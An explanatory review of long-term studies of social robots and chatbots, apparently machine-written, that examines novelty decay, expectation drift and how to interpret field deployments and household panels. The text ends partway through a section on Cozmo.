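# Novelty Decay and Expectation Drift in Long-Term Studies of Social Robots, Voice Assistants and Companion Chatbots

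## Why people respond differently to an agent over time

People often treat a social robot, voice assistant or companion chatbot differently some months after they start using it. Many use it less or for another purpose, and some grow attached to it. Researchers have studied these changes for more than two decades, mostly in human-robot interaction. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 120 studies from 2003 to 2023 in which the same people met a robot repeatedly.

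The change can be large, as one household in the Atlanta area shows. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance, and visited them over six months. They brought a card listing 11 things that owners do with a Roomba, including cleaning, naming it, dressing it up and watching it for fun. The Atlanta household, labelled P29, ticked ten of the 11 two weeks after delivery and none, not even cleaning, at the last visit.

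Another household in the study, P20, had expected the Roomba to take over most of the vacuuming but ended up using it to clean spots. A woman in P11 kept using hers but could no longer say much about it, because she didn't keep track of it any more than she did her refrigerator or microwave.

A social agent is a robot, voice assistant or chatbot that people deal with through conversation or other social behaviour. A Roomba is a borderline case because it does not converse, but some owners treat it socially. One participant, P9, emailed the researchers the day after delivery to say that the robot's name had changed from Andreas to Ricky.

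The novelty effect is the part of a person's response to an agent that exists only because the agent is new to them. Novelty decay is the fading of that part with repeated contact. Expectation drift is change over time in what a person thinks the agent is, what it is for or what it can do. P20 went through expectation drift. P29 may have gone through novelty decay, but a card with no ticks is not enough evidence to be sure. The two can also occur together. In public deployments, according to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), engagement dips or changes as the novelty fades, while people's ideas of the robot's role develop or shift.

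By definition, the novelty effect can be positive or negative. Newness excites some people and worries others, and those who are worried respond more warmly as the novelty decays. The definition is also counterfactual, since it depends on how P29 would have treated the same robot in the same week had it already been familiar. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to infer the novelty effect indirectly, usually from the shape of a curve of responses over time.

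How people's responses to an agent change over time depends on which response is measured. Engagement is how much, how often or how attentively people use an agent, but researchers have measured many things under that name. In *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, Oertel, Castellano and colleagues (2020) reviewed 169 papers. Some define engagement as a state a person is either in or not in, others as a process of starting, maintaining and ending a connection. Some look at engagement with the agent and others at engagement with the task, which can differ because a child who has tired of a robot may still be working hard at the exercise. Attachment is a separate measure that covers signs of a bond, such as sadness at separation, and it can grow while hours of use fall.

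### Four mechanisms and their curves

Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. Psychologists have found it in nearly every animal they have tested. The response typically declines roughly exponentially, dropping steeply over the first few exposures and then leveling off. It recovers at least partly after a rest from the stimulus or a change in it. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in large display systems and virtual-reality learning environments, where novelty effects peak just after a system is introduced or modified and engagement then settles.

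People probably habituate faster to an agent that repeats itself more. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant felt better prepared as the sessions went on but reflected less, because the robot's side of the conversation had become predictable. *RoboCafé in the Open* points out that much of the work on robots in public places predates conversation based on large language models. Findings on the pace of habituation therefore come largely from agents with fewer responses, and may not apply to chatbots that seldom repeat a sentence.

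Mere exposure works in the other direction, making people like a thing because it has become familiar. In Robert Zajonc's 1968 experiments, participants rated nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces more highly the more often they had seen them, with most of the gain in the early exposures. A person influenced only by mere exposure would like an agent a little more at each meeting, with smaller and smaller gains. Social psychologists have found a similar effect between people, and *The persistence of first impressions* builds on that finding to examine whether it extends to robots. In a 1989 review of the exposure experiments, Robert Bornstein found that boredom can eventually reverse the growth in liking.

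An agent becomes more useful as owners learn which requests work and which rooms suit the robot, until it reaches the limit of what it can do. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) describe this as the normal course for tools, but argue that robots differ because people also look for rapport with them. Learning can also reduce use, because owners find out what the agent does badly. This seems to be why P20 cut back to spot cleaning.

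How people adjust to a robot over time depends on the task. In *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015) had 12 people work with one robot over eight weeks on a physical task and a cognitive one. The participants adapted to the robot on the physical task but found it more frustrating in the later weeks on the cognitive one. With only 12 people, the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a theory in which time alone wears down the response to a robot can't explain opposite trends in the same group.

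Expectation disconfirmation, the last of the four, comes from consumer research. Richard Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on what people expected and on the gap between that expectation and what they found. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = *a* × expectation + *b* × (performance − expectation)

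In Oliver's model, satisfaction depends on expectation and disconfirmation. People who expect something good tend to judge it kindly, but they also rate it lower when it falls short of their expectations and higher when it exceeds them. Oliver found support for the model in a two-stage field study of people who did or did not get a flu vaccination.

Takanori Komatsu and Seiji Yamada applied the idea to agents and called it the "adaptation gap", the difference between the functions a user perceives in an agent after using it and the functions the user expected beforehand. A positive gap should leave a good impression, and a negative one should put people off. In an experiment that Komatsu, Kurosawa and Yamada published in 2012, people with a positive gap took a robot's suggestions more often than people with a negative gap. This suggests that designers should promise little, for example by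 giving the agent a modest-looking body. The drawback, which follows from Oliver's first term, is that people who expect little may never try the agent.

Social robots are especially prone to a negative gap between expectation and experience. Laban and colleagues note that users come with high hopes and tend to see a robot as less social over time when it does not meet them. In an experiment outside the laboratory, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) followed users of a robot barista and found that prior attitudes and perceived trust were both associated with how useful, adaptable and likeable people considered it. An attitude is not the same as an expectation, though, so this finding is not a test of the gap itself.

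Oliver's model describes a single purchase. Applying it to an agent that people meet every week requires assuming that expectations move towards experience. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1, and a buyer expects a robot of quality 9 but gets one of quality 5. Anticipation before the first use is worth 4.5. Satisfaction drops to 0.5 at first use, rises to 1.5 when the buyer's expectation has fallen to 7, and reaches 2.5 when expectation matches reality. The numbers are invented, but whenever *b* is larger than *a*, satisfaction falls and then partly recovers even though the robot performs the same throughout.

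*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* covers 70 robots that stayed in homes for up to six months, with questionnaires and interviews at six points. Owners' evaluations fell at first and rose later, which the abstract describes as congruent with the mere-exposure effect. Only the rise fits that effect, which on its own predicts that liking grows with familiarity from the first day. Changes in owners' expectations could explain both the fall and the rise, even if familiarity had no effect.

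### Liking and wanting

The four mechanisms don't distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, showed that reward has at least these two parts. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in key reward areas of the brain would no longer eat on their own, but their faces showed the normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. The rats still liked the sugar even though they had lost the drive to seek food. Berridge and Robinson argue that the reverse happens in addiction, where repeated drug use sensitises the wanting system, so craving grows while pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

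If this split carries over to social agents, questionnaires and usage logs can show different trends. People might open a companion chatbot more and more often while enjoying each conversation less, or speak warmly of a robot they no longer switch on. This is an analogy from research on rats, sugar and drugs, and frequency of use is at best a rough sign of wanting, because people also use things out of need or habit. P11 seems neither to have craved her Roomba nor to have taken special pleasure in it. Still, falling enjoyment is not enough evidence to infer falling use, or the reverse.

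### Why "the novelty wore off" is a hypothesis

Several of these processes usually happen at once, and their combined effect over time can take almost any shape. The table shows the sum of two of them, using invented numbers. The appeal of newness halves each week in every row, and the rows differ only in how strong that appeal is at the start and how useful the agent is.

| Agent | First use | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
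|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting at first, of little use | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| Exciting at first, useful once learned | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 |
| Unexciting at first, useful once learned | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 | 0.1 + 8 = 8.1 |

The first agent shows a fall, the second a dip and a recovery, and the third a rise, although novelty decays at the same rate in all three. The direction of change therefore doesn't show whether novelty had an influence. A rise can occur while novelty decays, and disappointment could produce the fall in the first row without any novelty decay. An average can also change without any change in how individuals respond, because people leave the study (attrition) or the maker updates the product.

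Some researchers use "novelty effect" to mean the decline itself as well as its cause. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025), a paper on attention training for people with intellectual disabilities, uses the term for the drop in interest, and with it in performance, that often appears over repeated sessions. Used this way, the term describes the decline without explaining it. Aoyagi, Fukumori and Yamamoto are more careful in *Partner robot impression change through long-term evaluation* (2021), where they name a novelty effect and a familiarity effect as separate reasons why impressions of a robot change.

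Studies have found that people's responses to an agent can improve or worsen over time. Laban and colleagues had 39 people talk to Pepper, a humanoid robot, by video call ten times over five weeks. As the weeks went by, participants disclosed more about themselves and rated the robot as more social and more competent. Their article also describes an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis, in which people chatted with Mitsuku, a chatbot, seven times over three weeks. Their feelings of friendship declined, and they said that Mitsuku had become predictable after the first session.

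Pepper mostly asked questions and listened, which is easier to do well ten times than keeping up an open conversation, so the contrast may have more to do with the agent's task than with its type. Both groups in the Pepper study had all ten talks and differed in whether the questions mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic, so some of the extra disclosure could come from practice at answering personal questions on a screen. Because the sessions were prearranged, the study also could not show whether people would have stopped turning up, which is the most common sign of fading interest.

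Single events can also temporarily change how people respond to an agent. In *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study*, Walters, Oskoei and colleagues measured how close people let a robot come. Preferences changed mostly in the first two sessions and then held fairly steady for four weeks, apart from short periods when some participants kept the robot further away, which seemed to follow malfunctions. Anyone who had measured only during one of those periods might have concluded that people come to like robots less over time.

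Novelty decay can be tested as a hypothesis where its predictions differ from those of rival explanations. If habituation caused the decline in response, people should respond more strongly again after a few weeks without the agent, or when it gains a new repertoire. If disappointment caused it, the decline should be largest among the people who expected most. If owners have learned the agent's limits, they should keep using it for the things it does well, as P20 did.

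### What counts as "long-term"

Many researchers define a long-term study as one that continues after the novelty has worn off. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) sorts interactions into short-term, medium-term, long-term and life-long, and starts the long term after the novelty effect has faded. In the best-known version of this definition, from Leite, Martinho and Paiva's survey of the early field, *Social Robots for Long-Term Interaction* (2013), an interaction becomes long-term once novelty no longer biases the user's view of the robot. Because this definition depends on the user's state rather than a fixed number of weeks, it can suit robots as different as a toy and a hospital robot.

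Defining a long-term study as one that continues after the novelty has ended is circular, because the usual evidence that it has ended is that people's responses have stopped declining. A study therefore counts as long-term if responses have levelled off and as too short if they are still declining, so no result could contradict the claim that responses are stable in long-term use.

In the Roomba study, for example, Sung and colleagues scheduled their fourth visit two months after delivery because earlier research suggested that routine, post-novelty use begins around then. That research was a nine-week trial by Kanda and colleagues of Robovie, a robot that schoolchildren played with in class. Households need not get used to a robot vacuum cleaner on the same timetable. The researchers also used the number of ticks on the activity card to judge both whether a household had moved past the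 novelty phase and whether it was adopting or rejecting the robot. P29's blank card could therefore mean that the household had settled into a routine with the robot or that it had given the robot up.

Matheus and colleagues avoid the circularity by counting sessions. Their review treats a study as long-term if the same users had more than three sessions across three consecutive days. That threshold is low, since four sessions can meet it and P29 was still ticking ten boxes out of 11 after two weeks. But anyone can check it, and it doesn't assume when novelty ends. It is better to report the number of sessions and weeks, and to use the evidence to find out when novelty ends.

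### Is novelty noise?

These definitions rest on a common view of novelty, which Robohub's *On the Novelty Effect in Human-Robot Interaction with Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard* (2019) describes as typical. In this view, a new thing makes people behave differently for a while, and then they probably go back to normal, so early behaviour is a disturbance to wait out. In 2005, Kidd and Breazeal advised researchers worried about novelty to let participants interact with the robot a little before collecting data.

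Smedegaard, a researcher at Aarhus University, challenged this view in a 2019 paper, *Reframing the Role of Novelty within Social HRI*, and more fully in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* (2022). She first argues that novelty means different things to different researchers. Some psychologists treat it as surprise and others as unfamiliarity. Animal behaviour researchers treat it as a threat or an opportunity, motivation researchers as a basic human need, and marketing researchers as a selling point. Even within neuroscience, three papers she compares use six kinds of novelty between them and define none consistently.

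Smedegaard is right to distinguish surprise from unfamiliarity. Surprise may be over after one session while unfamiliarity lasts for weeks, so a single warm-up session could remove the surprise but leave the unfamiliarity. Her remedy is less convincing. She wants a shared framework in which the different notions of novelty all involve a disruption of sense-making, where what a person already knows is no longer enough to understand a thing or act on it. She calls the assumption that they have this common core reasonable, but doesn't argue for it at length. If surprise and unfamiliarity fade at different speeds, measuring them separately may be more useful than uniting them under one concept.

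Her second claim is that novelty effects are informative. People who meet a robot for the first time are working out what it is, and some of their conclusions will last. Early behaviour may even shape later attitudes. Smedegaard cites research on cognitive dissonance, in which people who have committed to a course of action adjust their attitudes to justify it. An experiment that nudges participants to treat a robot as a friend could help lead them to see it as one.

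Whether to discount early responses depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to predict use at six months has good reason to distrust them. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) argues that, with children, it is hard to tell the effect of novelty from the robot's own contribution, so short and early sessions do not reliably predict how the interaction will develop. Adding participants does not solve this problem, because enthusiasm they share raises the average instead of cancelling out as random noise would. But early responses are essential for studying how people come to terms with a robot. In the study by Walters and colleagues, most of the adaptation took place in the first two sessions, which a warm-up period would discard.

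A weakness of the claim is that it can explain opposite results. Smedegaard discusses two experiments on whether robots make people more creative. Kahn and colleagues found an effect, and Alves-Oliveira and colleagues did not. She suggests that the robot's novelty may have stimulated creative thinking in the first experiment, and that participants in the second, who had no chance to build a rapport with the robot beforehand, may have reacted badly to its novelty. That could be true, but if novelty helps when people react well to it and hinders when they react badly, the explanation will fit any result unless researchers measure those reactions separately.

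Her third and boldest claim is that social robots are "radically" novel in a way that most gadgets are not. A new phone adds to what people already know about phones, while a social robot doesn't fit clearly into the category of living or non-living things. Several studies have found the same individuals treating a robot as both. Kahn and colleagues have proposed that such robots may come to form a new category of being.

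People's responses to large displays and virtual reality also surge early and then settle, as *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* describes, and so do their responses to the Roomba. This would count against Smedegaard's claim about radical novelty if the term meant a distinctive pattern of response over time. But she uses it to mean how deeply a thing disturbs people's categories, which need not show in how excited they get. A person can stop staring at a robot and still have no settled idea of what it is. Her position is consistent, but it can't be tested with usage logs and liking scores, the data most long-term studies collect.

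A harder question is whether the mixed classification is a novelty effect. If people still see robots as partly alive after living with them for years, the response does not exist only because the robot is new. Smedegaard replies that the response matters because it is happening now, whether or not it continues. That is a fair reason to study it, but it does not show that novelty is the cause. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same owners the same questions about what their robot is, on the day it arrives and again a year later.

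## Observing robots in schools, offices and shops

The most direct way to find out whether people tire of a robot is to put one where they are free to ignore it. In a field deployment, researchers install a robot in a corridor, lobby or shop for days or months and record how people use it. Unlike in the Pepper study, nobody has booked a session, so people return only if they choose to. The drawback is that researchers have little control. A school can tell them who each child is, but in a shop they rarely know who the passers-by are or why they stopped. Few deployments have a comparison group, so it is hard to say what the same people would have done with a different robot, or with none.

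### Robovie in two Japanese schools

Takayuki Kanda's group at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, published the first of its two school trials in 2004. The researchers put two Robovies, humanoid robots that could shake hands, hug and play rock-paper-scissors, in an open corridor of an elementary school affiliated with Wakayama University. For two weeks, first-graders and sixth-graders could play with them at break times. The robots spoke simple English to encourage the children to learn it. Each child wore a name tag with a radio chip, so the researchers could log who was near a robot and for how long.

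The log for the 109 sixth-graders covers nine school days. On the first day, children pushed one another to get to the front and shouted at the robots. The excitement soon faded, but for the rest of the first week somebody was nearly always playing with the robots. In the second week the robots were alone more often, and near the end they were alone for half of the available time. The children who did come played much as they had in the first week, so researchers who scored only the quality of each encounter might have missed the decline.

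Kanda's group blamed the children's loss of interest on high expectations. A humanoid robot made such a strong first impression that the children wanted more from it than it could do, and the crowd around it overwhelmed its abilities. The group expected the problem to shrink as robots became more common. This explanation is expectation disconfirmation, but the trial can't confirm it, because children who had simply seen everything the robots could do would have lost interest on the same schedule.

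The children also took a listening test on six phrases the robots used, such as "hello" and "shake hands please", before the trial and after each week. Average scores rose by less than ten percentage points. Time spent with the robots in the second week predicted how much a child had improved by the end, but time spent with them in the first week did not. The effect was modest (standardised effect size 0.33) and held after the researchers controlled for each child's first test score and the presence of friends.

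The children who kept visiting the robot after the crowd had left learned more English. Perhaps a robot teaches better when children aren't competing for its attention. Or, since the children chose how long to stay, those who still visited in the second week may have been the ones who cared about English. Either way, a one-week trial would have shown large crowds and no link between playing with the robot and learning.

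For the second trial, Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction*, designed Robovie's behaviour to hold interest for longer. The robot called children by name and seemed to learn, because it showed a new child at most ten of its 100 behaviours and unlocked the rest as the child spent time with it, up to 180 minutes. It confided in children who played with it often. After 120 minutes a child might hear that Robovie liked chatting, after 420 that it liked the class teacher, and after 540 that it supported the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team.

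One Robovie stood in a fifth-grade classroom of 37 children for nine weeks. The children could play with it during the 30-minute break after lunch on 32 days, a total of 960 minutes. A child needed more than half of that time to earn the baseball secret.

In the first two weeks Robovie was almost never alone, though the number of children around it was already falling. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came each day, with more on days when rain kept everyone indoors, and the numbers gradually fell. Robovie began telling children secrets in the fourth week, and the secrets became popular. When it would not tell a child a secret, a classmate who had already heard one passed it on. At the start of the eighth week the teacher announced that Robovie would leave at the end of the ninth. More children then gathered around it, but most of the newcomers only watched, and the number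 who played with it did not rise. The children also compiled a list of its secrets on the blackboard.

Kanda and colleagues concluded that the robot had successfully kept interacting with many children for two months. Sung and colleagues cite the same trial as an example of novelty wearing off, because play became less frequent. Both descriptions are accurate, since some children kept visiting the robot regularly while the class as a whole lost interest. The late rise probably had more to do with the announcement than with anything the robot did.

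Steady interest lasted one week in the first trial and several in the second, but the trials cannot show whether the new behaviours caused the difference. The second trial also had a different school, younger children than the sixth-graders, one robot instead of two and a classroom instead of a corridor, and no class had the robot without the secrets. Testing such features requires an experiment that varies them deliberately, as some later studies do.

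### What happened with QRIO

In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) changed a robot's behaviour partway through a deployment. They brought QRIO, a 58-centimetre humanoid made by Sony, into a room of about a dozen toddlers at the University of California, San Diego. It spent 45 sessions there over five months in 2005, averaging 50 minutes each. The children could leave for another room or the playground at any time. A human operator sent the robot a brief suggestion roughly every two and a half minutes, such as a direction to walk in or a cue to dance.

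To measure the quality of the interaction, the researchers picked 15 of the 45 sessions at random and showed the videos, in shuffled order, to five students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students turned a dial up or down as they watched.

For the first 27 sessions QRIO used its full range of behaviours, and quality rose steadily, but the robot also changed during this phase. At first it seemed unresponsive, because children had gone by the time it waved at them. From session 11 it giggled whenever someone touched its head, which showed the children that it was reacting to them.

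The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, and quality dropped sharply. In the first six of these, QRIO danced to the same song 20 times with ten-second gaps. Quality fell within each session along a roughly exponential curve, with most of the loss in about the first seven minutes, or five playings of the song. An expensively choreographed dance did no better than a simple program that moved the robot in response to what its cameras picked up. In the other nine sessions, the operator tried to improve the dancing by adjusting when it started and stopped, but this didn't work. Quality returned to its earlier level only in the last three sessions, when the researchers restored QRIO's full repertoire.

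Later papers often describe the study by Tanaka's group differently. Sung and colleagues describe a three-month study in which the group used dancing to try to hold the children's interest, which declined anyway. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, write that interest fell despite efforts to keep things novel, and that some toddlers ignored the robot after about two months. These accounts may draw on an earlier conference paper by Tanaka's group, but they do not match the full deployment. Interest grew for 27 sessions and fell in the predictable phase, when the researchers narrowed the robot's behavior to dancing.

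The recovery is good evidence for habituation. Toddlers develop quickly, so part of the early rise could reflect five months of growing up, but growing up can't explain a fall followed by a recovery. However, the last phase had only three sessions, so the evidence for the recovery comes from student ratings of three sessions at most. Counts of how often the children touched QRIO also rose, fell and rose again, although Tanaka, who operated the robot, also coded the touches.

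The room also held two comparison objects, which most deployments lack: a teddy bear and a motionless toy robot that looked like QRIO. Children often handled the toy robot roughly but never treated QRIO that way. They hugged the toy robot from the first day but less and less as the months passed, while they hugged QRIO more often. Nobody hugged the bear. By the last sessions, the children touched QRIO where they touched each other, mainly on the hands and arms.

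Children cried when QRIO fell over, and the researchers advised the teachers to tell them not to worry. The teachers instead taught the children to be careful with the robot, because they feared the children would otherwise learn to push each other down. After a month, the children seldom cried when it fell, and they helped it up. Some of their gentleness therefore came from the teachers' instruction, and children in another nursery might not treat a robot as gently.

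### Robots among passers-by

Tanaka and colleagues were sceptical about earlier robots that had held people's attention for months. Those robots typically told stories that changed over time, so it was unclear how much the robot itself added. One of their examples was Valerie, a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University that Gockley, Bruce and colleagues (2005) describe in *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction*. Valerie stood in the entrance to a building, gave directions, looked up weather forecasts and played a character. Over nine months many visitors kept using it every day, but few interactions lasted long.

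Frequent, brief contact is hard to interpret. People who work in a building pass its entrance anyway, so stopping there takes little effort. A short exchange could mean that a visitor got the forecast and left satisfied, or that the conversation was dull. Daily totals also hide turnover. If new visitors replace those who have lost interest, the total can stay steady while every individual's use declines.

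Radio tags are one way to recognise repeat visitors, and Kanda's group used them for a guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall. In a 25-day trial, published in 2010, the robot gave directions, recommended shops and chatted, with an operator helping it to understand speech. The researchers recorded 2,642 interactions. The robot could recognise the 235 visitors who signed up to carry a tag, and their questionnaire answers were positive. But people who agree to carry a tag probably like the robot more than the average shopper does, and the researchers could not tell whether visitors without tags were new or returning.

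Regular customers may also respond differently from occasional ones. Researchers who put a sales robot in a bakery found that its recommendations had a lasting effect on customers who came every week, but not on the others. An average over all customers would have hidden this difference.

### The supermarket wine robot

Researchers who can't follow individuals can still look for signs that curiosity is driving the behaviour they observe. Choosing wine in a supermarket is difficult and staff seldom advise on it, so a Dutch team built a robot to advise customers. The results were poor, and *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?* (Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues, 2024) asks why such robots have not yet succeeded as wine advisers.

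The team tried the robot in a small supermarket and found three things that made them suspect a novelty effect. The robot was meant for wine buyers, but the people who used it were shoppers with no plan to buy wine. People's behaviour around the robot suggested a very different opinion of it from the one they gave in the survey. Groups also used it more than individuals did. From this trial, the team developed indicators, with thresholds, for recognising a novelty effect in a deployment.

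The first finding is the most persuasive. People who don't want wine have little reason other than curiosity to consult a wine adviser, so a high user count would be misleading if most users didn't want wine. The gap between survey and behaviour is more ambiguous, because people may be polite when they rate a robot on a form, and their politeness might not fade as the robot becomes familiar.

Heavier use by groups is the least specific sign of novelty, because friends may enjoy playing with a robot together for as long as it is there. In *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019) observed 2,714 people as Robovie gave directions in a Japanese mall, and there too groups used the robot more often and for longer than individuals did.

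Researchers need to check any threshold for these signs against a deployment long enough for the novelty to decay. For instance, if the share of groups stays high after a year, it was never a measure of novelty. Until they do, the signs are best used as a warning that early figures may not last.

### Returning customers at RoboCafé

Most of these robots had a fixed stock of phrases. *RoboCafé in the Open* describes a newer kind, a robot arm that made coffee in a university building and talked to customers through GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. A team at Johns Hopkins University ran it on weekdays for three weeks and excluded three days because of set-up errors. The remaining 12 days included 148 orders and 108 customers, whom the team identified afterwards from video.

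Only 15 of the 108 customers, or 14%, ordered more than once. That share probably underestimates how many would return, because someone who first ordered in the last few days had little time to come back. The 15 made 40 return visits, and three people made 22 of those. Anyone who refused to be recorded could not order, so privacy-minded customers are missing from every figure.

The robot stored a summary of each conversation under the customer's email address, so that it could greet people as regulars and draw on what they had said before. It recognised them on only 16 of the 40 return visits, because on the other 24 they typed a new or misspelled address. The most frequent visitor came on 12 days and entered a different string of gibberish each time, so the robot always greeted them as a newcomer. The deployment therefore provides little evidence on whether being remembered keeps people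 interested, since most returning customers never experienced it.

Customers talked less when they came back. The robot answered a median of six utterances on a first visit and 0.5 on a return visit, and the share of visits with any conversation fell from 84% to 50%. Novelty decay could explain the drop, but so could changes the team made to the robot's behavior. On some days it made small talk, and on others it kept to the order, asked no follow-up questions and ignored remarks that did not seem meant for it. Because some days were excluded, all the remaining talkative days fell in the first two weeks and the whole third week was terse. Return visits tend to come late, so they were more likely to fall on terse days, when the robot answered fewer remarks by design.

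The same problem affects the number of orders. The median was 13.5 a day when the robot was talkative and eight when it was terse. Customers may have preferred the talkative robot, or they may have been losing interest as the weeks passed, and the schedule makes it impossible to tell which. Alternating the two styles evenly through all three weeks would have made it much easier to distinguish these explanations.

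Orders placed in a group also involved more conversation, with a median of eight answered utterances compared with two for people on their own, though the system could not tell who in a group was speaking. If people bring friends to see a robot the first time and later come alone for coffee, the friends' absence could explain some of the drop in conversation.

One customer found the volume knob of the speaker under the counter while visiting with a group. On two days in the third week, this person ordered a coffee and turned the sound off, the second time after telling the robot to stop talking. The software kept generating replies and logging them as spoken. The order count and conversation log made this person look like a returning customer who was willing to listen to the robot, when they only wanted coffee from it.

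## Repeated surveys and interviews with households that kept a robot

Researchers who put a robot in someone's home can go back and ask what people did with it and why. The log at RoboCafé could not show that a customer had turned the sound off, or why. In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times and can include those who have stopped using the robot. However, the participants are volunteers who usually get the robot free, answer partly from memory and know that a researcher will be back.

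Two of these panels are much larger than the others. One followed 70 households with a talking rabbit robot for up to six months, and their opinions of it fell and then recovered. The other followed more than 300 children with a toy robot for eight weeks, and their use of it declined.

### A talking rabbit in 70 homes

Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk, working in the Netherlands, ran the first panel from October 2012 to May 2013 and published the ratings in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*. Their robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimetre rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It took voice commands, read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. The researchers also set it to speak random phrases, which made it seem more alive. It spoke no Dutch, so participants needed some English or German.

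People's priorities changed with experience. Before the robot arrived, they focused on whether they could manage it (their control beliefs), which they judged from other technology they had used. Once they had the robot, usefulness, enjoyment, attractiveness and social presence (the sense of being with someone) mattered most. This makes the fall and recovery in ratings harder to interpret, because the same score can mean different things in the first week and the sixth month if people judge the robot by different standards.

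Twenty-one participants also agreed to interviews, which began two weeks before the robot arrived and ended six months after. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) used these 97 interviews to test a framework that divides acceptance into six phases. The researchers identified 1,663 experiences in the transcripts and sorted them by topic. A second person coded a third of the interviews, with substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.73).

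| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | Commonest topics (share of experiences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Two weeks before arrival | 21 | Imagining life with the robot (36%), preparing for it (14%) |
| Encounter | Day of arrival | 21 | Possible benefits (19%), imagining life with the robot (15%) |
| Adoption | Two weeks after | 18 | Exploring what it does (21%), discussing it with others (13%) |
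| Adaptation | One month after | 17 | Exploring what it does (15%), getting used to it (13%) |
| Integration | Two months after | 13 | Getting used to it (21%), fitting it into daily life (13%) |
| Identification | Six months after | 7 | Getting used to it (22%), benefits (11%) |

In the expectation phase, people have only second-hand knowledge. None of the participants had used a robot, so they compared it with familiar things, such as a media player or an alarm clock. In the encounter phase, people first meet the robot and can check their guesses. The adoption phase covers the first serious use at home and the decision whether to keep using the robot. Participants showed it to friends and tried out its functions, and by then their failed attempts were mostly due to the robot's faults rather than their own inexperience.

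During the adaptation phase, people adjust the robot to their own needs. Some participants had it greet them at certain times, while others cut its social features to a minimum. By the integration phase, the robot has a fixed place in the daily routine, perhaps in place of the radio, and people hardly notice it when they aren't using it. In the identification phase, it becomes a personal object that people feel attached to and use to show others who they are.

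The novelty had worn off by about two months, but most participants had not settled into steady use. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that losing novelty and forming a habit are separate processes. Researchers who start the "long term" when novelty ends may therefore be measuring people who have not yet decided what the robot is for. The timing also seems to depend on the device, since in an earlier smartphone study the novelty had worn off and owners had settled into steady use after four weeks.

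De Graaf and colleagues say that the interviews support the framework, because people mostly talked about experiences that belonged to the phase they were expected to be in. Some of that agreement came from the method, since the researchers held each interview when a phase should in theory begin and chose some questions to suit that phase, such as whether people were still excited or knew every aspect of the robot. They also allow phases to overlap, repeat or come in a different order, so few answers could count against the framework. The framework is more useful for describing change than for predicting when it will happen. At six months, for instance, participants were still mostly adapting the robot and fitting it into their lives, and had not fully reached the last phase.

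### Giving up on the rabbit

Some of the people missing from the later interviews had stopped using the robot. An earlier paper, *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017), collected reasons for refusing or abandoning it. *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (Cagiltay, White and colleagues, 2022) summarizes those reasons for three groups, which differ roughly in how far people got with the robot. Resisters had concerns about language and privacy. Rejecters were disenchanted, or found the interaction too restricted and troublesome. Discontinuers, who had used the robot for longer, gave reasons related to its adaptability and sociability.

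De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and must serve some practical purpose for them to keep using it. A test in the first week would therefore reveal the faults that make people give up early, but could easily miss that owners will have no use for the robot a few months later.

Most of the seven people who remained at six months said they valued the robot's sociability more than its usefulness, which complicates this advice. Perhaps people keep using a robot through the first months only if it is useful, and grow fond of it later. Or perhaps these seven liked its company from the beginning and stayed for that reason.

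### Cozmo and the other toys

Chiara de Jong, a communication scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues studied 321 children aged eight and nine who had a Cozmo robot at home for eight weeks and were free to ignore it (*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot*, 2024). Cozmo is made for fun and looks like a small bulldozer with a face on a screen. It makes speech-like sounds and plays games, and children can program it. The researchers surveyed the children six times and collected usage data from the robots.

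Beforehand, 82% of a larger group of 570 children said they would like to use the robot at home, according to the University of Amsterdam. Their interest depended on whether it seemed fun, how their parents would react and whether their friends would use it. Usefulness and ease of use made no difference.

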